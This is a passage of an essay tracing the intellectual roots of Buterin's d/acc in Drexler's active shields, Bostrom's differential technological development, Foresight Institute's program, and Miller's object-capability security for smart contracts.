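Drexler thought defense could win because it often does in nature. Living things still fight off bacteria and viruses after a billion years of evolution on both sides, and a defender has allies and supplies close at hand. But a species can survive a plague that kills a third of its members, and Drexler wanted a shield to do much better than that. He also proposed testing shields by letting engineers and hobbyists pit them against replicators of their own design inside sealed laboratories, so the search for a defense would also produce a collection of weapons. Nanotechnology Now (2004) published an alternative by the writer of *Nano*, who found active shields "seemingly suicidal" but admitted that criticizing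 them was much easier than proposing something that would work.

Drexler also considered stopping the research altogether, but concluded that a ban in one country would give another the lead, that nobody could verify a worldwide ban on machines too small to see, and that enforcing one would mean conquering nuclear powers. He did want "selective, intelligently targeted delay" of particular threats until defenses were ready. Bostrom later recommended mostly the same approach, slowing down dangerous technology and speeding up protective technology.

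Drexler's other example was missile defense. A country that can shoot down missiles can usually also shoot down its rival's defenses, so the rival has reason to be afraid. He suggested an automatic system in space that would fire only at a massive launch, could not distinguish one side's missiles from the other's, and would take no daily orders from any general. It would protect both sides "like a sea or a mountain range in earlier wars".

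Buterin used the same comparison, but the similarity is weak evidence that he had read Drexler. He credited Scott and Paine, and people have long relied on mountains and seas for protection against armies.

### Bostrom's principle and his Foresight audience

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) surveyed the ways humanity could die out or permanently lose most of its potential. Bostrom tried to rank the sudden disasters by how likely they were to cause extinction, and put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first. Following Drexler, he reasoned that a destructive replicator seemed considerably easier to build than a defense against it, so the world would probably be vulnerable for a period. He called the defense an "active shield" and cited *Engines of Creation* for it.

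Bostrom doubted that a ban would help much. If a technology promises large profits, somebody will probably develop it, and with self-replicating weapons a single violation could end humanity. But governments and researchers can influence how fast technologies develop, and sometimes in what order. He therefore recommended trying to "retard the implementation of dangerous technologies" and speed up beneficial ones, above all those that make other technologies less hazardous. He called this differential technological development, though most people now call it differential technology development.

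His first example was nanotechnology, where he wanted defense systems in place before many independent powers could attack. For biotechnology, he wanted to speed up research on vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics, and to delay biological weapons for as long as possible.

Bostrom cited nobody for the principle itself and introduced its name with the words "I want to call". But the rest of the paper shows his debts to Foresight's circle. Besides two books by Drexler, the bibliography lists five items published by Foresight or presented at its conferences. He also thanked the audience at Foresight's Senior Associates Gathering in Palo Alto, where he had presented an earlier version in April 2001. On May 12, he announced on a mailing list that he had a presentable version of the paper from "the most recent Foresight gathering".

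Mark Gubrud wrote a paper on nanotechnology and war for Foresight's fifth conference. In his abstract, which is in the Foresight Institute's archives, he concludes that the world will ultimately need "an integrated international security system". Bostrom used the same four words when he recommended creating such a system. They could have arrived at the phrase separately, but Bostrom very likely took it from Gubrud's paper, since he cited the paper elsewhere and thanked Gubrud for his comments.

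The meeting is weaker evidence about the principle. Bostrom may have brought it to Palo Alto with him, in which case Foresight's members learned it from him. He could also have heard about active shields elsewhere. In January 2001, for instance, members of the Extropians mailing list for futurists were arguing about them. Butler (2001), in *Re: Active Shields*, quoted Drexler's case for the shields and replied that people would also have to make themselves smarter and raise superintelligent machines well. But everyone in these debates was discussing Drexler's idea, and Bostrom credited him by name. Foresight's founders therefore influenced the literature that Buterin credited, at least on the problem of the attacker's head start and the idea of building a defense in advance.

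Bostrom was much more favorable to central power than Drexler had been. He thought nations should be ready to use force against a country that refused to regulate assemblers if all persuasion failed, even if that country had not attacked anyone. He counted surveillance among the technologies most worth promoting because it would help enforce regulations, though in a note he asked for David Brin's version, in which citizens can also watch the agencies that watch them. He also wanted superintelligence early, since it could speed up work on defenses against nanotechnology. Gubrud's phrase reflects the same thinking, since he had in mind arms control, inspections and collective security among states. So the borrowing from Foresight's conferences that is easiest to prove has little to do with decentralization.

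### From Oxford to Ethereum

Bostrom was at Yale when the paper came out in March 2002, years before effective altruism had a name. The movement later adopted his principle, and in 2022 Jonas Sandbrink, Hamish Hobbs, Jacob Swett, Allan Dafoe and Anders Sandberg developed it into advice for governments, companies and charitable funders. Buterin recommended their Oxford paper in his essay and reproduced its diagram of how the principle works.

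In Sandbrink and his colleagues' scheme, a funder or government can delay technologies that increase risk and speed up three kinds that reduce it, called defensive, safety and substitute technologies. With coal power, for example, flood barriers are defensive because they protect people from some effects of a warmer climate. Carbon capture equipment is a safety technology because it makes the power plant itself less harmful. Solar panels are a substitute because they provide electricity without coal. Timing matters for all three kinds, because they help most when they are ready before the harm occurs. But Sandbrink and his colleagues argue that the principle can still help after a harmful technology has spread, as coal had long before solar panels became cheap.

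Buterin made a similar point about solar power, though he did not call it a substitute technology. He argued that it became cheap because decades of concern about the climate led engineers, companies and governments to work on it.

The Oxford paper also has a link to Foresight that does not appear in Buterin's essay. Sandberg, the paper's last author, is among the seminar speakers whom Duettmann and her co-authors thank for shaping *Gaming the Future*. This is weak evidence that the program influenced Buterin through Sandberg. Sandberg had worked with Bostrom for years at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, so Bostrom is a much more direct source for what Sandberg wrote about Bostrom's own principle. Duettmann and her co-authors are also thanking Sandberg for what he told Foresight, not for anything he learned there.

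Buterin added the condition that defensive technologies should let people protect themselves "without reliance on large centralized actors". A government system that reads everyone's messages to catch people making biological weapons would fit Bostrom's principle if it worked, because it would protect people from a dangerous technology. Buterin would object that the same system could catch the government's critics, and that people would have no defense if the government turned bad. For pandemics, he preferred clean air and a nasal vaccine that people can give themselves, partly because they would reduce the pressure for mandates.

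He did not make this an absolute rule, and he praised the Montreal Protocol, a treaty among governments. But the rule changes which projects look attractive. The technologies Bostrom especially wanted to promote included surveillance and superintelligence, which are among the things Buterin warns about most in his essay.

### Two designs for decentralized defense

*Gaming the Future* sets the same condition and applies it to physical defense in a separate chapter. In her overview of the 2024 edition, Duettmann warns that cheap autonomous weapons and surveillance could lead to "pervasive robotic enforcement". She rejects solutions that increase a state's capacity for violence without checks on its use, and adds that such checks are weakening in the United States and nearly absent in China.

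The book's alternative is for many parties to monitor dangerous technology and one another. If five rival countries all kept sensors in the same laboratory, a weapon would go undetected only if all five missed it, and none could misuse the system without the others having a chance to see it. Duettmann thinks cryptography could keep such monitoring from exposing more than necessary. She concedes that these systems are hard to envision but sees early versions already in use, such as tamper-resistant "black boxes" that record what automated machines do and ordinary people filming the police with their phones.

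Brin had argued for this kind of mutual watching in *The Transparent Society* in 1998. Bostrom cited that book in 2002, and Brin later gave a seminar for Foresight's group, so Buterin could have found the idea in several places. But his essay treats surveillance mainly as a danger and gives mutual monitoring no comparable role in defending against weapons. Mutual monitoring is the most distinctive part of Foresight's design, and a reader who borrowed the book's plan for physical defense would probably have kept some of it.

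A fear of automated armies does appear in both texts. Buterin worried that a dictator with robot soldiers would no longer need to persuade anyone to fight. But he quoted the pseudonymous blogger 0xAlpha on this point, so he had a more direct source than Foresight.

Pandemic defense is a good test in the other direction because Buterin's plans for it are detailed. Besides clean air, he wanted cheap rapid tests, masks and vaccines that local manufacturers can produce. The projects he named include the vaccine developers RaDVaC and PopVax, and EPIWATCH, which searches public data for signs of outbreaks. Duettmann's overview describes biotechnology as a source of healthier lives and of possible mass destruction, but it doesn't mention vaccines, masks or clean air. This omission alone proves little, since an overview leaves out a great deal.

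Bostrom recommended vaccines, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics in 2002, so even a long discussion of vaccines in *Gaming the Future* would not be distinctive enough to show that Buterin copied from it. The unusual part of Buterin's plan is his insistence on open-source vaccines. He knew that policy from Balvi, which dates from 2021, before the book's first edition.

| | *Engines of Creation* | Bostrom | *Gaming the Future* | d/acc |
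|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who provides the defense | Leading democracies at first, then automated shields | Mostly states, with force as a last resort | Many parties that check one another | Individuals and communities where possible |
| Surveillance | Universal policing is about as dangerous as the threat | Worth promoting, ideally in both directions | Useful if many parties watch one another | Mainly a danger to freedom |
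| Most developed example | Shields against replicators | Defenses against nanotechnology and disease | Mutual monitoring of weapons | Defenses against airborne disease |

As the table shows, *Gaming the Future* and d/acc agree on who should hold power but differ on what defenders should do with it. *Gaming the Future* proposes letting people see more of what others are doing, so that nobody can prepare an attack in secret. Buterin mostly wants to make people harder to hurt, so that they need to know less about one another. The two approaches can work together, but they require different inventions.

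### The trouble with sorting technologies

Everyone from Drexler to Buterin assumed that people can tell a defensive technology from a dangerous one. Nielsen (2024) raised serious doubts about this in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, less than seven weeks after Buterin's essay. He had discussed these subjects with Buterin and others. Many of the people he talked to thought it was obvious how to classify a given technology, but they disagreed on the answer. One would say that a brain-computer interface was obviously defensive because it helps people keep up with AI, while another would call it obviously offensive because a company or government could use it to control them.

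Nielsen gave four more examples. The ability to retaliate may deter a nuclear attack, but it requires weapons that can destroy cities. A missile shield protects the people under it but may also tempt their government to strike first, since it would have less to fear from retaliation. An army could keep a vaccine for itself and release the disease. Spraying particles into the upper atmosphere might cool the planet, but it might disrupt the Indian monsoon and the harvests that depend on it.

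Bostrom's paper counted building superintelligence as a way to reduce risk, but Nielsen doubted that many people in 2024 would still agree. He suspected that the classification depends partly on what people are worrying about, which in 2002 was nanotechnology.

Buterin anticipated this objection in his essay, conceding that any division of technologies into offensive, defensive and neutral would be imperfect and that the same technology can play different roles at different times. Nuclear weapons favor attackers, for example, while he considered nuclear power roughly neutral and good for people. He compared "defense" to "freedom", an idea people don't dismiss as useless even though they disagree about whether high taxes reduce it or protection from poverty increases it.

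This is a fair defense of the principle as a general outlook, but it is less help to someone deciding which laboratory to fund. It also depends on the unclear cases being marginal, and three of Nielsen's five are close to the center of Buterin's essay. Buterin counted missile defense as a defensive technology, vaccines were his best-developed example, and he recommended brain-computer interfaces.

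A better reply is to judge particular designs instead of whole technologies. Drexler's missile shield would protect both sides and fire only at a massive launch, so it would not make a first strike safer for either of them. An army cannot easily withhold a vaccine if the recipe is public and local factories can produce it. Buterin's condition that defenses be decentralized makes it harder for one party to turn them into weapons.

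But openness also carries risks. Bostrom described how Australian researchers trying to develop a contraceptive for mice accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half the vaccinated ones. They soon published the work, and scientists suspected that a similar change would make human smallpox deadlier. An open-source policy for vaccines does not require anyone to publish such findings. But someone still has to decide which findings to withhold, and that person would have some of the central power that d/acc tries to avoid.

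Nielsen (2026) took the objection further in *Which Future?*, arguing that a deep enough understanding of nature is "intrinsically dual use", because learning to make a virus safer for gene therapy also teaches scientists something about making one more dangerous. Scientists may not recognize a danger until it is too late. In 1954, the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb exploded with a yield of 15 megatons instead of the expected 6, because its designers had wrongly assumed that one of the two kinds of lithium inside would not react.

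For the same reason, Nielsen had little faith in restrictions on the tools. Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of the genomes they used to train the AI model, but he thought it nearly certain that others could add them back with further training. He compared such restrictions to trying to make fire-safe matches. Societies control fire with building materials, alarms and inspections, and by one estimate the United States spent more than $300 billion on fire safety in 2014.

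Nielsen doubts that anyone can sort technologies reliably, but in practice he is close to d/acc. Like Buterin, he wants to protect buildings and bodies against new diseases. He also wants safety systems that do not depend on trusted authorities, which he calls "a single point of failure". His objection mostly weakens the part of the principle about which research to hold back. It weakens the case for protecting people directly less, because clean air helps against a new virus even if nobody foresaw which discovery would make that virus possible.

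Nielsen is closer to *Gaming the Future* on surveillance than Buterin is. He thinks some monitoring is unavoidable and looks to cryptography to limit what the watchers can learn. One of his examples is a check on synthetic DNA orders that works on encrypted data. He cites Brin's book in the earlier notes and credits the cryptocurrency community with many striking ideas of this kind. Nielsen is a physicist outside both groups, but he shares their worries and reached similar conclusions.

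### Two claims of descent

The claim that d/acc descends from Foresight's old debates about nanotechnology is easy to confuse with the claim that it descends from the Intelligent Cooperation program. One way to separate them is to ask what would probably have happened without the debates, and then what would probably have happened without the program.

Without *Engines of Creation* and the discussions Foresight organized around it, Bostrom would have lacked his main example and much of his reading on the subject. He might still have stated the principle, since the case for developing vaccines before biological weapons doesn't depend on nanotechnology. But he would have had to work out why an attacker starts ahead and how people could prepare a defense in time, problems Drexler had already described. D/acc therefore inherited the idea of building defenses first from Drexler, by way of Bostrom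 and the effective altruists. This conclusion is better supported for the problem Drexler described and the shield he proposed than for the general rule, which Bostrom presented as his own.

Without the program, Buterin would still have had Bostrom's principle and the Oxford paper. *Gaming the Future* came to defense more directly, since Peterson had founded Foresight with Drexler and Miller had worked with him on Paretotopia. The program and d/acc share a source for the idea of building defenses first, because the book and d/acc both go back to Drexler.

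The condition that defense should not depend on a central authority is best explained as independent convergence between Foresight's program and Buterin. Buterin could not have taken it from the Bostrom of 2002, who was ready to use force against a country that refused to regulate. Drexler wanted checks and balances, but he relied on a leading power with an overwhelming military advantage. Foresight's program and Buterin both went further than Drexler's checks and balances, but they used different inventions, and Buterin drew on his own experience with Ethereum and Balvi.

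## Smart contracts and object-capability security in blockchain software

Buterin learned much of his distrust of central authority from working on Ethereum. If people around Foresight influenced Ethereum's design, they would also have influenced d/acc indirectly, even if Buterin had never read *Gaming the Future*. Mark Miller is the most likely link, because he had been designing software for markets and contracts since the 1980s.

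### Agoric computing

In 1988 Miller and Drexler published three papers on agoric computing, named after the Greek word for a marketplace. They proposed that programs should trade with one another for what they need. A program that needed the processor urgently could outbid one that could wait, and nobody would have to plan the whole system centrally. According to Agoric, one paper sets out the general idea, another works out auctions for processor time and storage space, and the third compares models of evolution.

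The idea grew out of a conversation about programming, which Miller recalled in a podcast interview that Agoric published. When he explained encapsulation, which keeps other components from tampering with a component's data, Drexler compared it to what the economist Friedrich Hayek had written about property. Hayek had pointed out that people make plans mostly in ignorance of everyone else's, and that the plans conflict less often if each person controls some resources that nobody else can touch. Programs written separately can conflict for the same reason.

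In the papers' *Acknowledgments*, Miller and Drexler thank Peterson and Robin Hanson for suggestions and name the Foresight Institute among the organizations that made the research possible. They also thank David Friedman, whose forecast about cameras and encryption Buterin cited in 2023. So Friedman was in touch with Foresight's circle twenty years before the book containing that forecast came out. This makes it somewhat more likely that he was a source for Peterson's talk about "meatspace" as well as for Buterin's essay.

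Miller's distrust of central power predates this work. In 1977, he heard that the US government was holding back the paper on RSA, the first public-key encryption method. He got a copy, duplicated it at several copy shops and mailed it anonymously to computer clubs and magazines. The government allowed publication early the next year. Miller does not claim to have influenced that decision, but he says the experience radicalized him.

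Miller did not foresee blockchains, however. The agoric papers assumed that somebody would invent secure electronic money. He had sketched a scheme in 1987, which he now calls "really terrible", and had never thought of money without a central issuer. He expected many competing currencies, as Hayek had recommended, and thought customers would abandon any that failed.

### Szabo's smart contracts

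Nick Szabo, a programmer and legal scholar, coined the term "smart contract" in the early 1990s. In *Smart Contracts*, Szabo (1994) gave the example of a car bought on credit. If the owner stopped paying, the software would give control of the keys to the bank, though he thought it should not do this while the car was moving at freeway speed. In a longer essay with the same main title, Szabo (1996) called the vending machine a primitive ancestor of smart contracts. It completes a sale without a clerk, and it is secure enough because breaking it open costs more than the coins inside are worth.

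Szabo had almost certainly come across Miller and Drexler's work. In 1994 he listed "agoric allocation of public network bandwidth" among existing crude smart contracts, and his 1996 references include an "Agorics web site". "Agoric" is a rare word, and Miller and Drexler had made it the name of their approach. But Szabo mentioned it only in passing, next to card terminals and electronic invoices, and took his main principles from contract law, economics and cryptography.

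Szabo also borrowed from Miller on security. *Formalizing and Securing Relationships on Public Networks* (Szabo, 1997) included capabilities, the kind of access right that Miller worked on, among the building blocks of smart contracts. In *Scarce Objects*, Szabo credited Miller for a distinction between two kinds of capability. He also pointed out that the basic design lets someone with access to a resource use it without limit. To fix this, he proposed issuing a fixed number of tickets, each good for a limited amount of use.

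The influence also ran from Szabo to Miller, and probably more strongly. Miller says Szabo's vision of smart contracts had a "tremendous influence" on him. In the 1990s Szabo also tried to explain to him the principle that blockchains would later use. A company can be more trustworthy than any of its employees if it divides their duties so that nobody can steal alone. A group of computers can apply this principle more thoroughly by all running the same calculation and comparing the answers. Miller says he did not understand this until he saw how Bitcoin and Ethereum worked.

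In the Foresight podcast *The Agoric Approach to Computing*, Miller and his Agoric colleague Dean Tribble say they had a vision of smart contracting in the mid-1990s, well before blockchains. That date does not establish that their vision came before Szabo's 1994 essay. Tribble had also helped design AMiX, which the podcast's summary calls the first smart contracting system.

### How object-capability security works

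Most operating systems set a program's permissions according to the account it runs under. If Alice uses a program to sort a list of names, it runs with all of her permissions. The program needs only the list, but it could delete every file she owns. Programmers call this approach an access control list because the system lists, for each file, the accounts that may open it.

An object-capability system works differently:

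1. A new program can use only what its creator supplies, and can do nothing else to the rest of the computer.
2. It can gain access to more by creating objects itself, or by receiving a reference from a program that already has one. It cannot make up a reference to something it has never received.
3. Anyone who holds a reference can use the object. The system does not check the holder's name.
4. The holder can pass the reference on, and can add restrictions first, like a hotel that issues a key card which stops working at noon.

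*Uphold Voluntarism*, the digital defense chapter in the 2024 edition of *Gaming the Future*, compares object-capability security to sending a parcel. If you gave the courier your house keys so he could fetch the parcel, he could take anything else too. Handing him the parcel is safer, because the worst he can do is lose or damage it. Computer scientists call this the principle of least authority.

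Duettmann, Miller and Peterson concede in the chapter that access lists have one advantage, because a list of names makes it easier to find out who caused harm and to stop dealing with them. Holders can pass references to others, so a system that relies on references needs some other record of who is responsible. The three recommend using capabilities to prevent harm and identities to deal with it afterwards.

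### Alice pays Bob

Miller, Chip Morningstar and Bill Frantz applied this design to money in *Capability-based Financial Instruments* (2000). They objected that every new kind of electronic contract effectively needed its own cryptographic protocol, and that these were too hard and expensive to design one at a time. They wanted standard parts that could be combined, as chip designers combine ready-made logic gates without analyzing the electrical behavior of each one. They took the term "smart contract" from Szabo's 1997 paper, as the text reposted in *From Capabilities To Financial Instruments* (2008) shows.

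Their money is implemented in about 25 lines of E, a programming language that Miller designed for secure programs that run across several computers. It consists of purses, which are objects whose balances outside programs cannot change directly. Suppose Alice has a purse with 100 units, Bob has an empty one in the same currency, and Alice wants to pay him 10.

1. Alice uses her main purse to create a new, empty purse.
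2. She moves 10 units into the new purse, which leaves 90 in the main one.
3. She sends Bob a reference to the new purse.
4. Bob deposits 10 units from that purse into his own. The code checks that the purse is genuine and contains at least 10, subtracts 10 from it, and adds 10 to Bob's.

The code checks that a purse is genuine by using the software equivalent of a sealed envelope. Each purse can supply a sealed copy of the function that reduces its balance, and only purses of the same currency can open it. A counterfeiter could write a purse that reports a balance of a million units but could not produce a valid envelope, so the deposit would fail.

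Bob cannot take Alice's other 90 units, because she never gave him a reference to her main purse. But she still has a reference to the new purse and could empty it before he makes the deposit, so he should not hand over goods until the deposit succeeds. If she sends him her main purse by mistake, he can take everything in it. Both also have to trust whoever controls the mint, the object that creates new money.

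### What an Ethereum token contract does

A typical token contract on Ethereum keeps a table of addresses and balances. To pay Bob 10 units, Alice signs a request with her private key. The contract checks that the request came from her address and that she has at least 10 units, then changes both balances. For a simple payment this is about as safe as the purse, since Bob gets his 10 units and no access to the rest of Alice's balance.

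The designs differ more when Alice wants another program, such as an exchange, to move her money for her. She has to tell the token contract that the exchange's address may withdraw up to a certain amount. When the exchange requests a withdrawal, the contract checks the exchange's address against its list of approvals. If Alice approves a million units to avoid doing this again, a thief who later finds a flaw in the exchange can take everything she has in that token, including money that arrived after she gave approval.

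Even a careful approval leaves room for an attack that security researchers call the confused deputy. Thousands of customers may have given the exchange permission to withdraw their money. A thief sends the exchange a request that names Alice as the payer and himself as the recipient. If the programmers forgot to check that the payer is the person making the request, the exchange passes it on, and the token contract pays because the request comes from an address Alice approved. With purses, the thief would have to supply Alice's purse, which he does not have.

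Changing an approval is also risky. If Alice lowers the exchange's limit from 10 to 5, a dishonest exchange can withdraw 10 before the change takes effect and another 5 afterward.

| What goes wrong | With purses | With addresses and approvals |
|---|---|---|
| A thief names Alice as the payer | He fails without a reference to her purse | He succeeds if an approved contract does not check who is asking |
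| A service she uses has a flaw | She can lose what is in the purse she gave it | She can lose up to the approved amount, even from later deposits |
| Someone tricks her | She loses whatever purse she hands over | She loses whatever payment or approval she signs |
| The issuer wants to create extra money | Holders must trust whoever controls the mint | The contract's public code can rule it out |

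*Ethereum Object Capabilities*, a post on the developers' forum Ethereum Magicians, makes a related point about finding mistakes, using the example of a function that only a contract's owner should be able to use. With an access list, the programmer has to add a line that checks for the owner, and a reviewer has to notice if the line is missing, which people are bad at. With capabilities, a person without the reference cannot call the function.

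The post also mentions reentrancy attacks, which can exploit a contract that sends money before recording the withdrawal. The recipient can request another withdrawal before the first is recorded and get paid twice. In 2016 a thief used this kind of mistake to drain The DAO, an investment fund that ran as an Ethereum contract. In E, a program can send a message that waits in a queue until the current step is finished, so the contract always records one withdrawal before handling the next request.

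If a currency built from purses runs on one company's computer, the company can switch the computer off or alter the code, however well Miller's language protects the customers from one another. A blockchain is designed to solve that problem. Miller came to see a blockchain as a computer built out of agreement among many parties, on which his purses and contracts could run.

### Which blockchain software uses Miller's methods

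Agoric is the clearest case of inheritance, since Miller is its chief scientist and Tribble one of its founders. Its technology comes from E by way of JavaScript, the language used for most interactive web pages. Miller joined the JavaScript standards committee in 2007 and helped develop SES, a secure version also called hardened JavaScript. Under SES, a program can run a stranger's code and control exactly what that code can access. Many old JavaScript programs still work under it, which matters because more than 20 million programmers already know the language.

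On top of this, Agoric has a common format for digital rights, which covers money, tickets and a person's place in a contract. Suppose Alice pays for the option to buy Bob's painting next year at a fixed price. The option has value, so she can sell it or use it in another contract whose programmer didn't have options in mind. The 2000 paper by Miller and his colleagues had already described contracts that create new tradable rights.

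Blockchains have a limited role in Agoric's vision. Miller thinks a few institutions, such as money and worldwide prediction markets, need a public ledger that everyone can check. He regards most contracts as local matters between a few parties, who can use ordinary computers and settle the results on a blockchain later. He also distinguishes two kinds of decentralization. On a blockchain, parties that distrust one another must agree on every decision, while on the web almost no decisions require everyone to agree. Miller had always worked toward the web's kind of decentralization.

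Ethereum's developers had access to these ideas but did not build the network around them. *Ethereum Object Capabilities* says that object capabilities are "urgently missing" from the Ethereum ecosystem and credits Miller and his team at Agoric with leading the work on them. The post describes Ethereum 2.0 as still to come, so it probably predates the network's major 2022 upgrade. It calls for wallets that give each application only the permissions it needs and let users revoke them. It also finds partial versions of the idea in existing software, including token approvals, which limit the amount a program can spend.

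Dan Finlay co-founded MetaMask, a wallet that many people use to reach Ethereum applications, and Duettmann thanks him for extensive comments on the book's draft. The acknowledgment is evidence of contact between Foresight's authors and an important Ethereum product, but it doesn't show that MetaMask adopted the book's methods. The wallet's code would be much better evidence of that. If it uses SES to confine programs written by outsiders, then that part of its design came from Miller, whether or not Finlay learned about it through Foresight.

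### What Ethereum's founders credited

Buterin's *Ethereum Whitepaper* (2014) links to Szabo's writing on smart contracts, according to the history site Early Days of Ethereum. Szabo also gave the keynote at DEVCON1, an early conference for Ethereum developers. The linked page, part of *Nick Szabo's Papers and Concise Tutorials*, explains step by step how to design a car lock that enforces a loan agreement. The lock keeps out thieves, lets in the lender if the owner stops paying, and shuts the lender out after the last payment.

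A reader who followed the link and went on to the 1997 paper would have found capabilities in its table of contents. But Ethereum moved away from both Szabo and Miller. According to the encyclopedia entry *Smart Contracts*, Buterin used the term in 2014 for a kind of software agent with its own Ethereum account that can make and receive payments. Szabo had meant an agreement between parties that carries itself out. An Ethereum contract can be such an agreement, but it can also be a game or a voting system. It usually identifies users by their addresses.

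Miller and Ethereum's founders therefore both took the idea of smart contracts from Szabo, who knew of agoric computing but did not derive his main principles from it. If another of Ethereum's founding documents credited Miller directly, that would show that the founders knew his work, but Ethereum's addresses and approvals would still not be object capabilities.

### The case for building security in from the start

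In *Uphold Voluntarism*, Duettmann, Miller and Peterson use this technical work in a larger argument about the survival of civilization. They first compare physical and digital attacks. A burglar has to spend time on every house, and a stronger wall takes more effort to get through. Malicious software can be copied with almost no effort, so an attack that works once can be repeated a billion times. But ordinary processors and programming languages already provide nearly perfect boundaries between programs, whereas enough force can break any physical wall.

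They argue that software is insecure because its makers have to open holes in those boundaries to let programs cooperate, and make the holes much too wide. Patching individual holes does not help when every program runs with all its user's permissions. The permissions have to change, starting from the foundations.

Their best evidence that this is possible is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what all other programs can do. It uses object capabilities, and its developers have a machine-checked mathematical proof of its security. A team of professional hackers also attacked it and reported no progress toward finding a usable flaw. The proof covers every possible input but depends on its assumptions. Hackers can ignore those assumptions, so the attack was a different kind of test, though it covered only some inputs.

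This is good evidence that a kernel can be secure, but weaker evidence about a whole banking system, which contains far more code and changes every week. The proof also assumes that the chip works as designed, and according to the chapter, American intelligence agencies have probably forced manufacturers to install backdoors. The chapter offers no direct evidence of this, but the general problem is real, because a buyer cannot look inside a chip. It notes that spreading a computation over a public blockchain avoids having to trust any single machine, but is expensive.

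For larger systems, they propose applying least authority at every level, from whole machines down to individual functions. They picture the total risk as a red square, with each round of precautions removing a ninth of what is left. Ten rounds would leave about 31 percent of the original risk, and twenty would leave about 9 percent. These figures only illustrate the principle. The pattern doesn't hold for old programs, because nobody can fix them from the inside, but a secure system can run an old program in a sealed compartment, where it can damage only its own files.

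Getting anyone to switch is the harder problem. A small company gains little from unusual security methods while thieves have bigger targets, and by the time it is large enough to attract them, it has the resources to manage the damage. The authors therefore hope for a "genetic takeover", in which a new system develops alongside the old one and gradually replaces it, as personal computers replaced mainframes. They expect the new system to come from cryptocommerce.

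None of this depends on the 2024 rewrite, because the first edition already had chapters on the takeover and on defending against cyber threats. Duettmann and Miller discussed the takeover for Foresight's podcast in *Genetic Takeover*.

### Whether theft makes software safer

The chapter repeats Miller's argument that theft weeds out insecure cryptocurrency software. It quotes the security expert Christopher Allen, who called Bitcoin a $100 billion bug bounty, meaning a reward for anyone who finds a flaw. The reward is much larger than any company would offer, and hackers can collect it without asking permission.

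Theft could remove most flawed programs over time. Suppose 1,000 programs hold cryptocurrency, half of them sound and half flawed, and each year thieves find and empty half of the remaining flawed ones. After three years only about 62 flawed programs are left, so 89 percent of the survivors are sound. But thieves have also emptied about 438 programs, and new, untested ones open every week. Users are exposed to these thefts as they happen and cannot tell in advance which programs will survive.

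The record of thefts is also mixed. Bitcoin's and Ethereum's ledgers have held up well, which impressed Buterin, but the contracts and businesses built on them have done much worse. Miller himself said in the Agoric interview that simple bugs in contracts written by experts had made hundreds of millions of dollars disappear overnight. Large thefts have continued since. If selection had already made programmers switch to secure methods, such bugs would have become rare.

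One reason is that hacked projects do not always fail. After The DAO lost its money in 2016, most of Ethereum's users adopted a changed ledger that gave it back, although the chapter assumes that victims have no such recourse. Exchanges also sometimes repay their customers and stay in business. Thieves can also trick people who have legitimate access, and a better-written program has no advantage against that kind of theft. The chapter concedes that phishing works on capabilities as well as on passwords.

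The chapter says that civilization has survived so far partly because human hackers have limited time, and that machines were already removing this limit. It cites a contest run by DARPA, the US military research agency, whose winning system found and exploited unknown flaws by itself. AI systems have become far more capable since then, and in May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that their ability to carry out cyberattacks on their own was advancing quickly. This supports the chapter's warning that small companies cannot count on being overlooked for much longer.

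But it also makes past survival less reassuring. In the example, the last 62 flawed programs survived because human thieves had trouble finding their flaws, and a better attacker might find most of those flaws in a month. A program that has held a fortune for ten years has resisted only the attackers of those ten years. A proof like seL4's remains valuable against better attackers because it covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet, as long as its assumptions hold. The book's argument for designing security in from the start is therefore stronger than its hope that theft will select for secure programs.

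### Buterin's list and the book's

Buterin recommends secure chips, isolated browser applications, zero-knowledge proofs, hardened operating systems and formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program does what its designers intended. The book covers much of this too, including seL4, a hardened system that has been formally verified, and SES, which isolates one piece of JavaScript from another.

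Most security engineers would recommend these things, however, so the overlap is weak evidence of influence. The lists differ on the items where copying would be easiest to recognize. Object capabilities are central to the book's design, but Buterin does not include them. He relies more on zero-knowledge proofs, which Ethereum's developers needed for their own network. He also looks to special chips for protection, while much of the book's discussion of hardware gives reasons not to trust the factory that makes it.

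The best explanation for the similarity between Buterin's essay and Foresight's program on this subject is that their ideas developed independently within the same engineering profession. The program's version comes from Miller's earlier work, so a reader in 2023 could have learned it from his papers without knowing that the program existed.

### What the workshops added

The technology in this section is older than the workshops and seminars. Miller and his co-authors published the purse in 2000, he began working on the JavaScript standard in 2007, and Agoric already existed when the seminar group met. The program could add people to discuss the technology with. Gernot Heiser, the computer scientist behind seL4, spoke to the group and appeared in Foresight Institute's session on the chapter about cyber threats. In another session, Allen discussed identity and security with Brian Behlendorf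 and the security researcher Alan Karp.

The program also covered how people would move from paper contracts to digital ones. For Foresight Institute's *A Peaceful Transition into Cryptocommerce*, Primavera De Filippi spoke about the difference between rule of code and rule by code, and the writer Jim Epstein argued for paying attention to the people who would have to use the new systems. Szabo had raised some of these legal questions in the 1990s, but by then there were working systems to examine.

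Foresight Institute's *Gaming the Future Book Club* was also linked to Ethereum. It invited readers to claim its bounties through Gitcoin, and Buterin learned from Gitcoin's funding rounds how badly decentralized groups respond to harm. Thousands of people used the platform, so this link doesn't establish that Buterin knew of the book. But it shows that Foresight was looking for readers among Ethereum's developers more than a year before his essay.

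The program's main contribution was to connect Miller's methods with AI. Miller and Drexler had already imagined markets of programs in 1988, but the 2000 paper was about money and contracts between parties who distrust each other. Duettmann presented cryptographic tools as a way to get the benefits of powerful technology without authoritarian control in her opening remarks at the October 2022 workshop, *The Long term Potential of Cryptocommerce*. In the book, AI systems would be subject to the same access limits as any other program.

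## Prediction markets and voluntary funding of public goods

Secure software can keep one program from taking another's resources, but people still need reasons to work together and ways to arrange it. *Gaming the Future* relies mostly on property, prices and contracts to provide these. Buterin has spent much of his career on new ways for groups to vote, bet and pay for shared projects. The book and Buterin's work both aim for cooperation without central command, and both draw on some of the same economists. In one case, ideas passed from Buterin to Foresight rather than the other way around.

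### From voluntary deals to Paretotopia

According to the book, voluntary deals should mostly be Pareto-preferred, because people who are free to refuse usually accept only if they expect to gain. Duettmann also argues that violence has declined and health and education have improved as people developed institutions for dealing with one another peacefully. She doesn't claim that freedom to refuse is enough by itself, since prices, property and contracts took thousands of years to develop.

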